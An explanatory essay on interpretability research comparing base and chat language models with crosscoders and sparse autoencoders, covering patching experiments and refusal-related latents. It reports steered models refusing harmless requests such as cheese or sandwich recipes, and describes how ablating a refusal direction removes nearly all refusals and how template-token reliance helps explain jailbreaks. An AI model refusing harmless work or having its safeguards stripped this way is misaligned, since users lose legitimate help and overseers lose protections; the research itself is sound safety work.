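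The translation formula in the appendix may make this worse. It multiplies the decoder vector by the map's matrix and then adds the map's constant term. Adding the constant is correct for an activation but not for a direction, because a direction is a difference between activations and the constant cancels out. If the code follows the formula, every translated latent contains the same extra vector, which would make different latents affect the second model more similarly and could raise their exclusivity scores. Qwen ends up repeating phrases about "the user" in three of the five published examples, although strong steering can cause repetition without this error.

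The steering results within a latent's own model are more convincing. One Qwen latent appears to control alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction made it produce pro-government statements, and subtracting the direction led to a more truthful answer. The effect held across 30 prompts, while steering Llama had almost no effect. Adding a Llama latent for American exceptionalism made Llama assert American superiority but did not change Qwen. Suppressing it in Llama had no notable effect, so there is less evidence that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

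When Jiralerspong and Bricken used prompts about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American superiority. This suggests that the latents are specific to China and the United States rather than representing propaganda or national pride in general. The comparisons with the other model are weaker evidence, because a dedicated latent has no decoder vector in that model. Steering it requires a translated vector, and a badly translated vector would also have no effect.

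They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material in the OpenAI model. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce the requested text, though it mostly invented the content. This is the clearest case of discovery because the researchers had not known about the difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to expect the political latents. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is not an independent replication.

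Anthropic's public account of the tool, also written by Jiralerspong and Bricken, describes the party-alignment feature as absent from the American models. The paper claims only that Qwen has a direction for this concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the concept in another way.

Anthropic also reports results from five crosscoders trained on the same two models with different random seeds or block sizes. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five and the American exceptionalism latent in four, while latents for narrower political topics, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. This shows that training finds the first two latents fairly reliably, but it doesn't test whether the method works on other pairs of models. A standard crosscoder also found the party-alignment latent, in a less exclusive form.

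Most latents in the exclusive blocks did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to produce candidates for researchers to verify. The largest model in their experiments has about 20 billion parameters, and according to Anthropic's account from March 2026, they had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

Dedicated blocks are less promising for comparing a base model with its chat version. One reason is that many of the chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues found fire mainly on the special tokens that mark turns, and the alignment procedure skips special tokens because it handles models that split text differently. A base model and its chat version normally split text the same way, so researchers could keep the special tokens when comparing them.

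The bigger difficulty is the "mirror features" that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary experiments on base and finetuned models. They connect these to the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed, in which both models have similar exclusive latents. We would expect mirror features if two nearly identical models each had thousands of latents reserved for it. Latent scaling could detect many of them, since a base model and its chat version share an activation space and the test needs no translation between them.

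## Testing causally whether chat features carry chat behaviour

A latent can pass both latent-scaling tests and still not affect the chat model's output, because later layers may not use it. Minder and colleagues therefore added chat latents to the base model's activations and measured how much closer this brought its output to the chat model's.

### The patching experiment

Replacing an activation during a run with a different one is known as patching. The experiment has five steps:

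1. Run a conversation through both models and record the output of layer 13 at every token, which gives $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$.
2. Feed both activations to the crosscoder's encoder to get the latent activations $z$.
3. Choose a set $S$ of latents and add their chat contributions to the base activation.
4. Put the result in place of $h^{\text{chat}}$ and run the chat model's remaining 12 layers on it.
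5. Compare the next-token distribution with that of the unmodified chat model.

The patched activation is

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}},$$

and its score is the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p^{\text{chat}})$, where $p_S$ is the distribution after patching. If one set of latents gives a lower divergence than another, Minder and colleagues conclude that it matters more for the chat model's behaviour.

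In the earlier two-dimensional example, the base activation is $(2, 0)$ and the chat activation is $(2, 3)$. The chat-only latent has activation 3 and chat decoder vector $(0, 1)$. Adding its contribution to the base activation gives $(2, 3)$, so the later layers receive the same input as in the chat model, and the divergence is zero.

Three controls show what the numbers mean:

| Control | Activation given to the later layers | What it measures |
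|---|---|---|
| None | $h^{\text{base}}$ | The full gap that the latents could close |
| All | $h^{\text{base}} + (\hat{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}})$ | How much of the gap the whole dictionary closes |
| Error | $h^{\text{base}} + (\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}})$ | How much the two reconstruction errors close |

Here $\varepsilon = h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error. The changes made by the last two controls add up to exactly $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$, so applying both would restore the chat activation.

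The All control does not follow from the printed formula for $h_S$. That formula only adds chat contributions, whereas the control also takes the base reconstruction away. In the example, putting both latents into the formula gives $(2, 0) + 2(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) = (4, 3)$, which counts the shared concept twice. The control gives the correct $(2, 3)$. Dumas and colleagues describe the same subtraction in their account of the experiment. A version of the formula that works for any set of latents, apart from the decoder biases, is

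$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}).$$

The two versions are similar for a chat-only latent, whose base vector is short. They differ more for a latent with a relative norm difference of 0.75, whose base vector is half as long as its chat vector. If both vectors point the same way and the base activation already contains the concept at half the chat model's strength, the printed formula raises it to one and a half times that strength.

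The chat model's last 12 layers produce the output in every condition, so even the None control is a hybrid rather than the base model. The encoder also takes the chat model's activations as input, so each latent's strength depends partly on the chat model. The experiment measures how much of the difference between the two models at layer 13 the latents can supply, and it can't detect differences that arise in later layers.

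Some differences seem to arise in later layers. Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B's base model with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions, but when asked who had trained it, early versions named ChatGPT and OpenAI. It identified itself as Google's Gemma only once the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. Every condition of the patching experiment takes those layers from the chat model.

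### Results on 512 conversations

Minder and colleagues used 512 conversations. The user requests came from a public dataset of instructional chats, and Gemma's chat model wrote the responses. They averaged the divergence over whole responses and separately over tokens 2 to 10. They left out the first token because a later test restores the chat activation at the position that predicts that token, which would have given the test an unfair advantage.

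With all latents included, each crosscoder removed about 59% of the divergence over full responses and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. They therefore capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference, even though the BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructs the activations more accurately.

Minder and colleagues tested the rankings on the matched lists from their latent-scaling comparison, which contain 3,176 latents from each crosscoder. They ranked each list from most to least chat-specific and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. If a ranking identifies latents that matter, patching in the top half should remove more divergence than patching in the bottom half.

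In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the latents ranked higher by norm difference removed more of the divergence. On tokens 2 to 10, the top half removed 50% of it and the bottom half removed 6%. The top half contains 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, but it removed almost two thirds as much divergence as the whole dictionary.

In the L1 crosscoder, the top half of latents by norm difference did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. Minder and colleagues then ranked the same latents by latent scaling, summing each latent's ranks on the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio. The half with the lowest ratios did much better, and on the early tokens it nearly matched the top half from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The L1 dictionary therefore contains latents that matter for chat behaviour, but ranking by norm difference doesn't identify them.

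The norm difference varies little among the L1 crosscoder's latents, because all 3,176 on its list are chat-only and so score between 0.9 and 1. Only 134 of the BatchTopK latents score that high, so that list covers a wider range. A score usually predicts less within a narrow range, which makes the contrast between the two crosscoders look larger than it would if both lists covered the same range. This can't fully explain the contrast, since latent scaling found a clear difference among the same L1 latents.

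The printed formula could also exaggerate the gap between 50% and 6%. If Minder and colleagues used it for these subsets, they would have counted shared content twice, with the largest excess in the bottom half, where base vectors are longer. Some of those latents might then have scored badly because the patch overshot. Repeating the test with $d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}$ would settle this.

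Firing frequency is a less likely explanation for the L1 result. Latents that fire often have more chances to change the output, but in the L1 crosscoder they tend to have high error ratios. The half that latent scaling ranked highest therefore probably fired less often, yet it removed more divergence.

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found the same pattern with much narrower confidence intervals. Other chatbots wrote the responses in that dataset, so the text is less typical of what Gemma produces. The crosscoder had also trained on conversations from the same source. The larger test makes it unlikely that the L1 result was due to chance in the original sample of 512 conversations. It did not include the BatchTopK crosscoder, so the 50% and 6% figures still come only from the smaller sample.

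### Chat behaviour in the reconstruction error

The Error control removed slightly more divergence than the All control over full responses. The crosscoder's reconstruction error therefore carries at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as its dictionary does. Dumas and colleagues round both reductions to 60%.

The two 60% shares add up to more than 100% because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the output. Suppose the dictionary's part and the error's part each shift the output by 1. If they shift it in the same direction, the full gap is $2^2 = 4$ and each patch leaves $1^2 = 1$, so each removes 75%. If the two shifts are perpendicular, the full gap is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ and each patch removes 50%. The real changes may be too large for this approximation, but the measured 60% is closer to the perpendicular case, which suggests that the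 dictionary and the error carry mostly different information, with some overlap.

The result is less surprising given how large the crosscoder's error can be relative to the difference between the models. The BatchTopK crosscoder leaves about 12% of the variance in the base activations unexplained. Since variance is a squared quantity, the length of the error is typically about $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 35\%$ of the activation's distance from the mean. If finetuning moved the activation by a similar amount, the error would be as large as the whole change. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations, which have most of their content in common, so it can do this well and still miss much of the difference.

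Work on ordinary SAEs also suggests that reconstruction errors contain information the model uses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. They split the error into this predictable part and the remainder, then added each part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each part improved the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

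A wider dictionary might recover only some of the missing behaviour. Engels and colleagues found that in middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs became wider at the same sparsity. This part also seemed to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. They studied SAEs on one model at a time, whereas the Error control transfers only the difference between two errors. It is still unknown whether that difference consists mainly of chat features that a wider dictionary would learn.

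On tokens 2 to 10, the dictionary did much better than the error. The All control leaves 22% of the divergence, and Minder and colleagues report that the Error control performed more than twice as badly, so it must leave at least 44%.

But the early tokens are a small part of most responses. Minder and colleagues found that the divergence was more than three times as high on the first nine tokens they measured as over all tokens. In a 300-token response where the early average is exactly three times the overall average, those nine tokens contribute 9% of the total divergence. Most of the difference between the two models' predictions is spread thinly over the rest of the response, where the dictionary works less well.

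### Why the early tokens differ most

Minder and colleagues say the high early divergence confirms a result from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). That study paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared chat and base models token by token along those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones.

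The two studies found the same pattern but measured different things. Qi and colleagues compared complete models on answers that a chat model would rarely write, while Minder and colleagues compared the chat model with a hybrid on answers the chat model had written.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues helps explain why later tokens differ less. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when they made its response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has seen enough refusals in its training text to continue one, so it behaves much like a chat model once its response begins with a refusal.

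The same thing probably happens in the patching experiment. At every token, the patched model sees the chat model's real response so far rather than its own. By token 50, the kind of answer is clear from the text, so a low divergence there doesn't mean that the patched model would have reached that point on its own. Even the measurements on tokens 2 to 10 start after the chat model has produced the first word, which may already determine whether the response is a refusal.

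*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the pattern to training. If the base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, finetuning has little to correct in later tokens, so the training signal is concentrated on the tokens that start the refusal. But *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a safety training method for reasoning models that keeps the divergence from the base model high throughout responses to safety prompts. A crosscoder that mainly captures early differences could miss more of what such training does.

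### Restoring only the template tokens

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark turns. Minder and colleagues therefore tried a patch that uses no latents. They gave the later layers the complete chat activation at template tokens and the base activation at all other tokens.

The template patch left a divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over tokens 2 to 10, which matches or slightly improves on patching in the most chat-specific half of the latents. Patching in that half removes about 50% of the early divergence, so the divergence before patching must be about 1 on the early tokens and less than about a third of that over full responses. By this estimate, the template patch removes about half of the early divergence but no more than about 30% over full responses, compared with 59% for the whole dictionary.

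A few positions can have such a large effect because later tokens attend to them. The template tokens between the user's message and the response come after the whole request, so the model can gather information about the request there and use it throughout the answer. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that chat models rely too heavily on this region when they decide whether a request is safe. They report that this reliance is widespread among safety-trained models and helps explain why jailbreaks work, and that detaching the safety mechanisms from the template region is a promising way to reduce the vulnerability.

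Their work concerns safety decisions, while Minder and colleagues measured predictions on general instructional chats. Together, the studies suggest that template tokens matter for more than refusals, but neither directly confirms the other's claim.

If copying the chat activation at a few template tokens works as well as adding 1,588 latents at every position, the success of those latents is weak evidence that the dictionary has divided chat behaviour into the right concepts. The latents might work mostly by carrying over much of the chat activation at those tokens.

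The two patches could also work differently. The template patch transfers everything in the chat activation at template tokens, including what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, while the latent patch can also add information at other tokens. To test this, researchers could patch in the same latents only at template tokens, then only at the other tokens. If patching only at template tokens kept nearly all of the effect, the latents would mainly be a partial description of the template activations.

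### What patching sets of latents can prove

The experiment gives good evidence that the top half of the BatchTopK list contains information the chat model uses, but it doesn't identify which latents are responsible. At most 134 of the 1,588 latents in that half are chat-only, and the rest have a substantial base vector. A few latents could produce most of the effect while many others do nothing, and the average would look the same.

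Strongly chat-specific latents account for only a modest part of the gap between the two models. When Dumas and colleagues patched in only the crosscoder latents with a single latent-scaling score below 0.3 or 0.6, they recovered about 10% to 20% of the gap, compared with 60% for the whole dictionary. Much of the dictionary's effect therefore seems to come from concepts that both models have but represent with different strengths or directions.

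Part of that effect may come from making the two halves of the hybrid compatible. The chat model's later layers were trained on activations from its own earlier layers. If finetuning slightly rotated the direction for a shared concept, the base version could disrupt the later layers' computation, and correcting the direction would lower the divergence without adding anything we would call chat behaviour. The None control contains both this mismatch and the missing chat information, so it can't separate their effects.

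Patching also creates activations that neither model produces by itself. A base activation with a few chat latents added might trigger an unusual response in the later layers. Comparing two halves of the same list partly addresses this, since both halves create hybrids. The comparison would be stronger if the two patches also had the same length, because otherwise the top half might change the output more only because it changes the activation more. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which the choice of comparison changed the result. SAE errors seemed unusually damaging compared with random changes of the same length, but the effect disappeared when other researchers instead used changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

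Adding latents to the base activation tests whether they are sufficient to produce part of the chat model's predictions. It doesn't test whether the chat model needs them. For that, researchers would start with the chat activation and remove the same set:

$$h_{-S} = h^{\text{chat}} - \sum_{j \in S} z_j\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}).$$

If $S$ contains every latent, this is the same as the Error control, apart from the decoder biases. In that control, removing the dictionary's share of the difference restores at least 44% of the divergence on the early tokens, so the dictionary as a whole is necessary for part of the chat model's predictions. There is no matching result for the chat-specific latents alone.

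An average over 512 instructional chats is a poor measure of how much latents for rare situations matter. A latent for dangerous requests would seldom fire on these chats, so it could have almost no effect on the average and still determine whether the model refuses to explain how to build a bomb.

### Steering and ablating one latent

Minder and colleagues also tested individual latents by steering the chat model. They added a latent's chat decoder vector at every position in the user's input, then let the model respond without further steering. They set the strength to $\alpha$ times the latent's highest activation on held-out text.

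Steering with two refusal latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder changed how the model answered "How do I make cheese?" Latent 70149 fires on requests for harmful instructions. Steering with it at $\alpha = 1$ made the model say it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, because the process needs specific knowledge and safety precautions. Latent 20384 fires on stereotypes. Steering with it at $\alpha = 5$ made the model warn that stereotypes about this topic were harmful.

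Steering links a particular latent to a particular kind of behaviour, which the set experiment can't do. The two responses differ in ways that match the texts on which the latents fire. If each latent only made refusal more likely in general, we wouldn't expect the model to bring up stereotypes when asked about cheese. The model also generates its own text during steering, so an early change can affect everything that follows.

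In both cases, the model went on to explain how to make cheese. Minder and colleagues suggest that the model can recover despite the steered input. This fits the finding that chat training has its largest effect on the opening of a response. It also shows that a latent can trigger the first sentences of a refusal without controlling the whole answer.

This demonstration used only one prompt, and the steering strength for latent 20384 was five times its highest observed activation. At that strength, the model's response may not reflect what the latent does in normal use. A stronger test would use many prompts and compare each latent with other directions of the same length, including shared latents that fire on similar text.

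Researchers could run the opposite test, ablation, by giving the chat model harmful requests on which latent 70149 fires, subtracting the latent's contribution, and counting how often the model still refuses. A large drop in refusals would show that the model relies on the latent for those requests. If refusals continued, the latent could still play a part, because several other chat-only latents fire on overlapping kinds of harmful request and might be enough by themselves. Removing the latents one at a time and then together would show whether the latent has no role or whether the others make up for its removal.

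## What the chat-specific features represent and whether they are new

The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B has 134 chat-only latents, most of which pass the latent-scaling tests. To interpret a latent, Minder and colleagues read texts from five bands of its activation strength, from barely active to close to its maximum. They guessed which concept it represented, then wrote prompts to confirm or refine the guess.

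They describe 15 of the 134 latents and chose them for being interpretable, so the list shows what kinds of concept turn up and not what a typical latent is like. For five of them, two similar prompts produce very different activations:

| Latent | Apparent meaning | Strong activation | Weak or no activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2138 | questions about the model's own experiences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
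| 14350 | false statements by the user | the Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| 6583 | information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| 4622 | requests for a detailed answer | a detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | a one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| 10925 | requests for a summary | summarise this text (100.6) | critique this text (16.7) |

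Latent 4622 also activates at 19.9 for a "super short" recipe, so its activation falls as the user asks for less. Latent 69447 seems to measure the requested length and is strongest when the user asks for a paragraph. Others fire when a request lacks information needed to answer it (58070), when the user wants something rewritten (54087), or after a joke (50586).

Some of these pairs are better controlled than others. The recipe prompts differ only in the length requested. The two questions about fear differ in tense as well as in who is afraid, so "When are you scared?" would be a fairer comparison. The Texas example is both false and surprising, so a latent for surprising claims would give the same result. A true but surprising statement, such as that Paris, Texas has an Eiffel Tower, could distinguish between these explanations.

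### Several latents for refusal

Minder and colleagues tried four latents related to refusal on the same four prompts. Latent 70149 fires on "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) and not at all on the other three. Latent 20384 ignores the bomb but fires on "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) and on a user who dislikes French people (47.9). It also ignores the fourth prompt, "Should sex hurt?", which is sensitive without being a stereotype. Latent 7736 fires on all four, with activations between 42 and 65, and seems to stand for sensitive content in general. Latent 24613 seems to respond to harmful content, strongly to one prompt and weakly or not at all to the others. (A summary table in the paper appears to swap the descriptions of 20384 and 24613, but the example prompts and the steering results both tie 20384 to stereotypes.)

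A fifth latent, 38009, fires after the model has refused. Its activation reaches 44.8 after the model declines to insult Swiss people and 29.1 after it refuses to say where Paris is. The second request is harmless, so the latent follows the refusal, whatever the reason for it. These latents suggest that chat training separates several reasons for refusing, which a single "refusal feature" would not distinguish.

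### Why so many fire on template tokens

Of the chat-only latents, 40% have more than half of their activations on template tokens, which is a large share given that each turn adds only about five such tokens. The proportion ranges from 16% for latent 14350, which responds to false statements, to 97% for latent 38009. Latent 62019 also responds to false statements, but 48% of its activations are on template tokens. Latents 14350 and 62019 may therefore represent the same concept at two places, where the user makes the claim and where the model is about to answer.

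Template tokens also complicate the claim that these latents are specific to the chat model. Base models have had little reason to learn what these tokens mean, and in both crosscoders, most of the chat-only latents with the lowest latent-scaling ratios fire mainly on them. For example, latent 4622 has a reconstruction ratio of only 0.08, and 93% of its activations are on template tokens. The base model can probably represent a request for detail when it reads the word "detailed", so it is more likely that finetuning taught the model to carry that information forward to the tokens just before its answer. The latent would then be specific to the chat model because of where it fires, even though the base model already had the concept.

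### Scoring descriptions automatically

Reading latents by hand is slow, and people can find patterns in almost anything, so Minder and colleagues also used an automated pipeline by Paulo and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, reads 30 texts on which a latent fires, ten from each third of its activations, and writes a description.
2. The pipeline selects 30 new texts on which the latent fires and a set of texts on which it does not.
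3. A language model uses the description to predict which of these texts activate the latent. The better the predictions, the higher the score.

The score depends heavily on the texts chosen as negatives. If they were random, the description "people from other countries" would score well for the stereotype latent, because few random texts mention nationality. Minder and colleagues instead chose negatives that resemble the activating texts in meaning, comparing them with a separate model that turns texts into vectors. To score well, a description has to separate stereotypes from ordinary remarks about, for example, France.

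The scores cover the same matched lists of 3,176 latents from each crosscoder as the earlier comparisons. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with the highest error and reconstruction ratios scored much worse than the rest. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well whatever their ratios. Latents with low ratios had similar scores in both crosscoders.

The low scores may come from how often the latents fire rather than directly from the artifacts. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high error ratios also fire more often, and a latent that fires often may mix several concepts that no short description covers. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, frequency and the ratios are not linked, so either explanation fits the even scores there. Those scores also come mainly from latents that are not labeled chat-only, since these make up most of the BatchTopK list.

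A high score is also weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's real concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary SAEs on different amounts of data and found that more data did not consistently raise automated interpretability scores. In several settings, SAEs trained on less data scored higher. Choosing training activations for their variety instead of at random improved the scores in 79% of matched comparisons but made reconstruction worse. Scores of this kind also cannot show whether a concept is new, because a description of an old concept predicts activations just as well.

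### How an old concept can look new

Dumas and colleagues expect crosscoders to learn chat-specific latents for some concepts the base model already has, because finetuning can teach the model to use those concepts in new contexts. For example, the base model might have a direction for "this claim is false" that it uses when reading articles that debunk rumours, but not when reading a user's message in a chat. Finetuning might only teach it to use the same direction in chats. The crosscoder could then learn a latent that fires on users' false claims, with a long vector for the chat model and a near-zero vector for the base model, as if finetuning had created the concept. Latent scaling would not detect the reuse, because the latent doesn't fire on the articles. Minder and colleagues leave the problem open.

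### Evidence that finetuning reuses concepts

Refusal is the best-studied example, and base models already refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions, counting responses that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests. The base models must therefore have had some way of telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because refusing indiscriminately would have raised the rate for harmless requests too.

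To find out whether base and chat models refuse in the same way, they used a method from Arditi and colleagues. They averaged a model's activations over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as a refusal direction $r$, scaled to length one. Removing it from every activation $c$ at every layer and token gives

$$c' = c - (c \cdot r)\,r,$$

so nothing remains along $r$. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, this removed nearly all refusals. Adding the direction instead made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and a direction taken from the chat model also worked. Kissane and colleagues conclude that finetuning these two models strengthened a mechanism they already had.

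These may not be pure base models. Both were released after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text could contain its refusals. Commenters on the post also pointed out that Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for safety, and that Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5. The result may therefore not generalise to models trained on ordinary web text, but this matters less for model diffing, which only looks for what finetuning added to the base model that developers started from. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests. In a follow-up check reported in the comments, Pythia 12B refused 13% of the time, and 100% when the prompt introduced a helpful AI assistant, though in many of those refusals the model said it was unable to comply.

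The result makes it less likely that latent 70149 represents an entirely new concept of harmful requests, but the two findings are hard to compare. Kissane and colleagues studied the 9B version of Gemma 2, and their refusal direction may differ from the latent's direction. They also had to alter the official chat template because the base model handled it badly. Minder and colleagues used the official template in their training conversations, so their base model may lack the latent's direction because it can't follow the format. Repeating latent scaling on the same requests in plain text would test this. If the ratios rose sharply, much of the latent's apparent novelty would come from the template.

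The twin latents in the L1 crosscoder provide more general evidence for reuse, since many of these pairs share a direction but fire in different contexts. Some of the BatchTopK latents also look less new on closer inspection. Latent 2138, which represents questions about the model's experiences, has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, the fourth highest of the 134, so the base model's reconstruction contains nearly half as much along this direction as the chat model's. Part of this could come from overlap with unrelated directions, but the base model might well already represent questions about somebody's feelings, and finetuning might have tied that representation more closely to the assistant.

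### Evidence that finetuning adds concepts

LLaMA 1 7B is the main counterexample in *Base LLMs refuse too*. The base model refused in short, blunt statements, while its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand or be able to help. Removing that direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Removing the direction found in Vicuna's own activations stopped Vicuna from refusing, but removing the base model's direction did not.

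This suggests that finetuning gave Vicuna additional or different mechanisms for refusing. But LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, and the direction measured in it may have been poor. Even a new refusal mechanism could act on a concept of harm that LLaMA 1 already had, so the evidence is stronger for a new response than for a new concept.

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder have near-zero error ratios, which is some evidence that they represent new concepts. If finetuning had mostly applied old directions to new inputs, we might also expect the dictionary to contain other latents that have the same directions and activate on the old inputs. The search for such twins in this crosscoder found none, but it could have missed a concept that the base model represents with several latents.

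Some of the concepts also seem useful only to a model that has to answer as itself. A base model continues text by many authors, some of whom would know today's gold price, so tracking what information it can't access would help it little. This argument depends on how we label the latent, though. "Information the model can't access" sounds like a new concept, but "question about current events" would fit the gold and baseball examples just as well, and a base model surely has that concept. Testing the latent on a question about the user's middle name would help decide between the two labels, since the model can't access the answer and the question isn't about current events.

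### A test that would separate the two

Researchers could test for reuse directly by looking for the concept in the base model on text where the latent does not fire. They could run the base model over a large, varied corpus, project each activation onto the latent's chat vector, and read the highest-scoring passages. For the false-statement latent, finding many debunked claims would suggest reuse. They would need to do the same for other directions of similar size as a comparison, because every direction has highest-scoring passages and people are good at finding a theme in them.

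The base model might also represent the concept in a different direction. To check, researchers could train a linear classifier on the base model's activations to distinguish, say, true statements from false ones, then test it on unfamiliar topics. The two results together would narrow down the possibilities:

| Latent's direction carries the concept in the base model | A classifier finds the concept in the base model | Most likely explanation |
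|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Old concept and direction, used on new inputs |
| No | Yes | Old concept, represented in a new direction |
| No | No | Concept new at this layer, or stored in a form the classifier can't read |

The classifier could also pick up information that the base model contains but never uses. Steering the base model with the latent's direction, or removing that direction, would show whether later layers respond to it, as they did to the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B. If developers have saved checkpoints from finetuning, they could also track how the direction changes. A reused direction should already be active on some text at the start and spread to chats during training, whereas a new one should have no consistent meaning at first.

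### Would another training run find the same latents?

A latent that reflects something about the model should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, but many features of ordinary SAEs change with the random starting point. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that the features still span similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do reappear.

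These results suggest that latents from different training runs may cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently. Two perpendicular arrows can describe every point on a sheet of paper, and so can the same arrows turned by 30 degrees. If this is true of the refusal latents, another run might still capture harmful requests and stereotypes, but with a different boundary between them. We could then be more confident that the chat model represents sensitive requests in this part of its activations than that it distinguishes these particular reasons for refusing.

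Ghosh and colleagues measured how reproducibility depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, keeping the number of training steps fixed, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the full SAE with far less data, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well with too little data for its individual features to be reproducible. The 29% is hard to judge by itself, because even two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens might not match completely.

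None of these results concerns crosscoders. Minder and colleagues trained theirs on about 100 million tokens each of web text and conversations, but they do not report training a second BatchTopK crosscoder from another seed and matching its latents with the first, so we don't know how many of the 134 would reappear in a second run. Rare features tend to be the least stable in ordinary SAEs, so the chat-only latents, which fire often, may be more likely to reappear. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's repeated runs, latents for broad political topics also reappeared more reliably than those for narrow ones.

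Minder and colleagues found a latent for knowledge limits and one for questions about the model itself in both the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for Gemma. They did not test whether the two crosscoders learned the same latents, and the latents may differ, because their activation patterns do. For knowledge limits, 93% of the L1 latent's activations are on template tokens, compared with 39% for the BatchTopK latent. For questions about the model, the figures are 72% and 28%.

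A proper test would train several BatchTopK crosscoders with different seeds and mixtures of text, then match their latents by both their chat vectors and the tokens on which they fire. It should compare relative norm differences as well as labels, because all 134 chat-only latents score only just above the cut-off. A slight change in decoder lengths could remove the label from many of them even if the new crosscoders learned all the same concepts.

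## Comparing models with a single-model sparse autoencoder

Researchers have to train a new crosscoder for every pair of models, and a second training run may divide the same concepts into latents differently. Comparing models with an ordinary SAE takes less compute. Researchers train the SAE on one model, or download an existing one, and apply it to the model before and after finetuning, so every latent has the same definition in both versions.

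### One dictionary for both models

The calculation is short. Run the same text through both models, encode both sets of activations with the same SAE, and take the difference in each latent's average activation:

$$\Delta_j = \overline{z_j(h^{\text{after}})} - \overline{z_j(h^{\text{before}})}.$$

If a latent for sarcasm has an average activation of 0.2 before finetuning and 0.9 after, the change $\Delta_j$ is 0.7. The latent has the same decoder vector for both models but a separate activation for each. In a crosscoder, the two models share the latent's activation and have different decoder vectors. The single-model comparison can therefore show that finetuning changed how the model uses an existing concept, which may appear in a crosscoder as a new concept.

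This only works if the SAE still describes the finetuned model. For Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, it mostly does. The table compares two SAEs of about 131,000 latents, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. Both learned from general text, and the table gives their results on more of it:

| SAE trained on | Applied to | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Increase in prediction loss |
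|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model | Chat model | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
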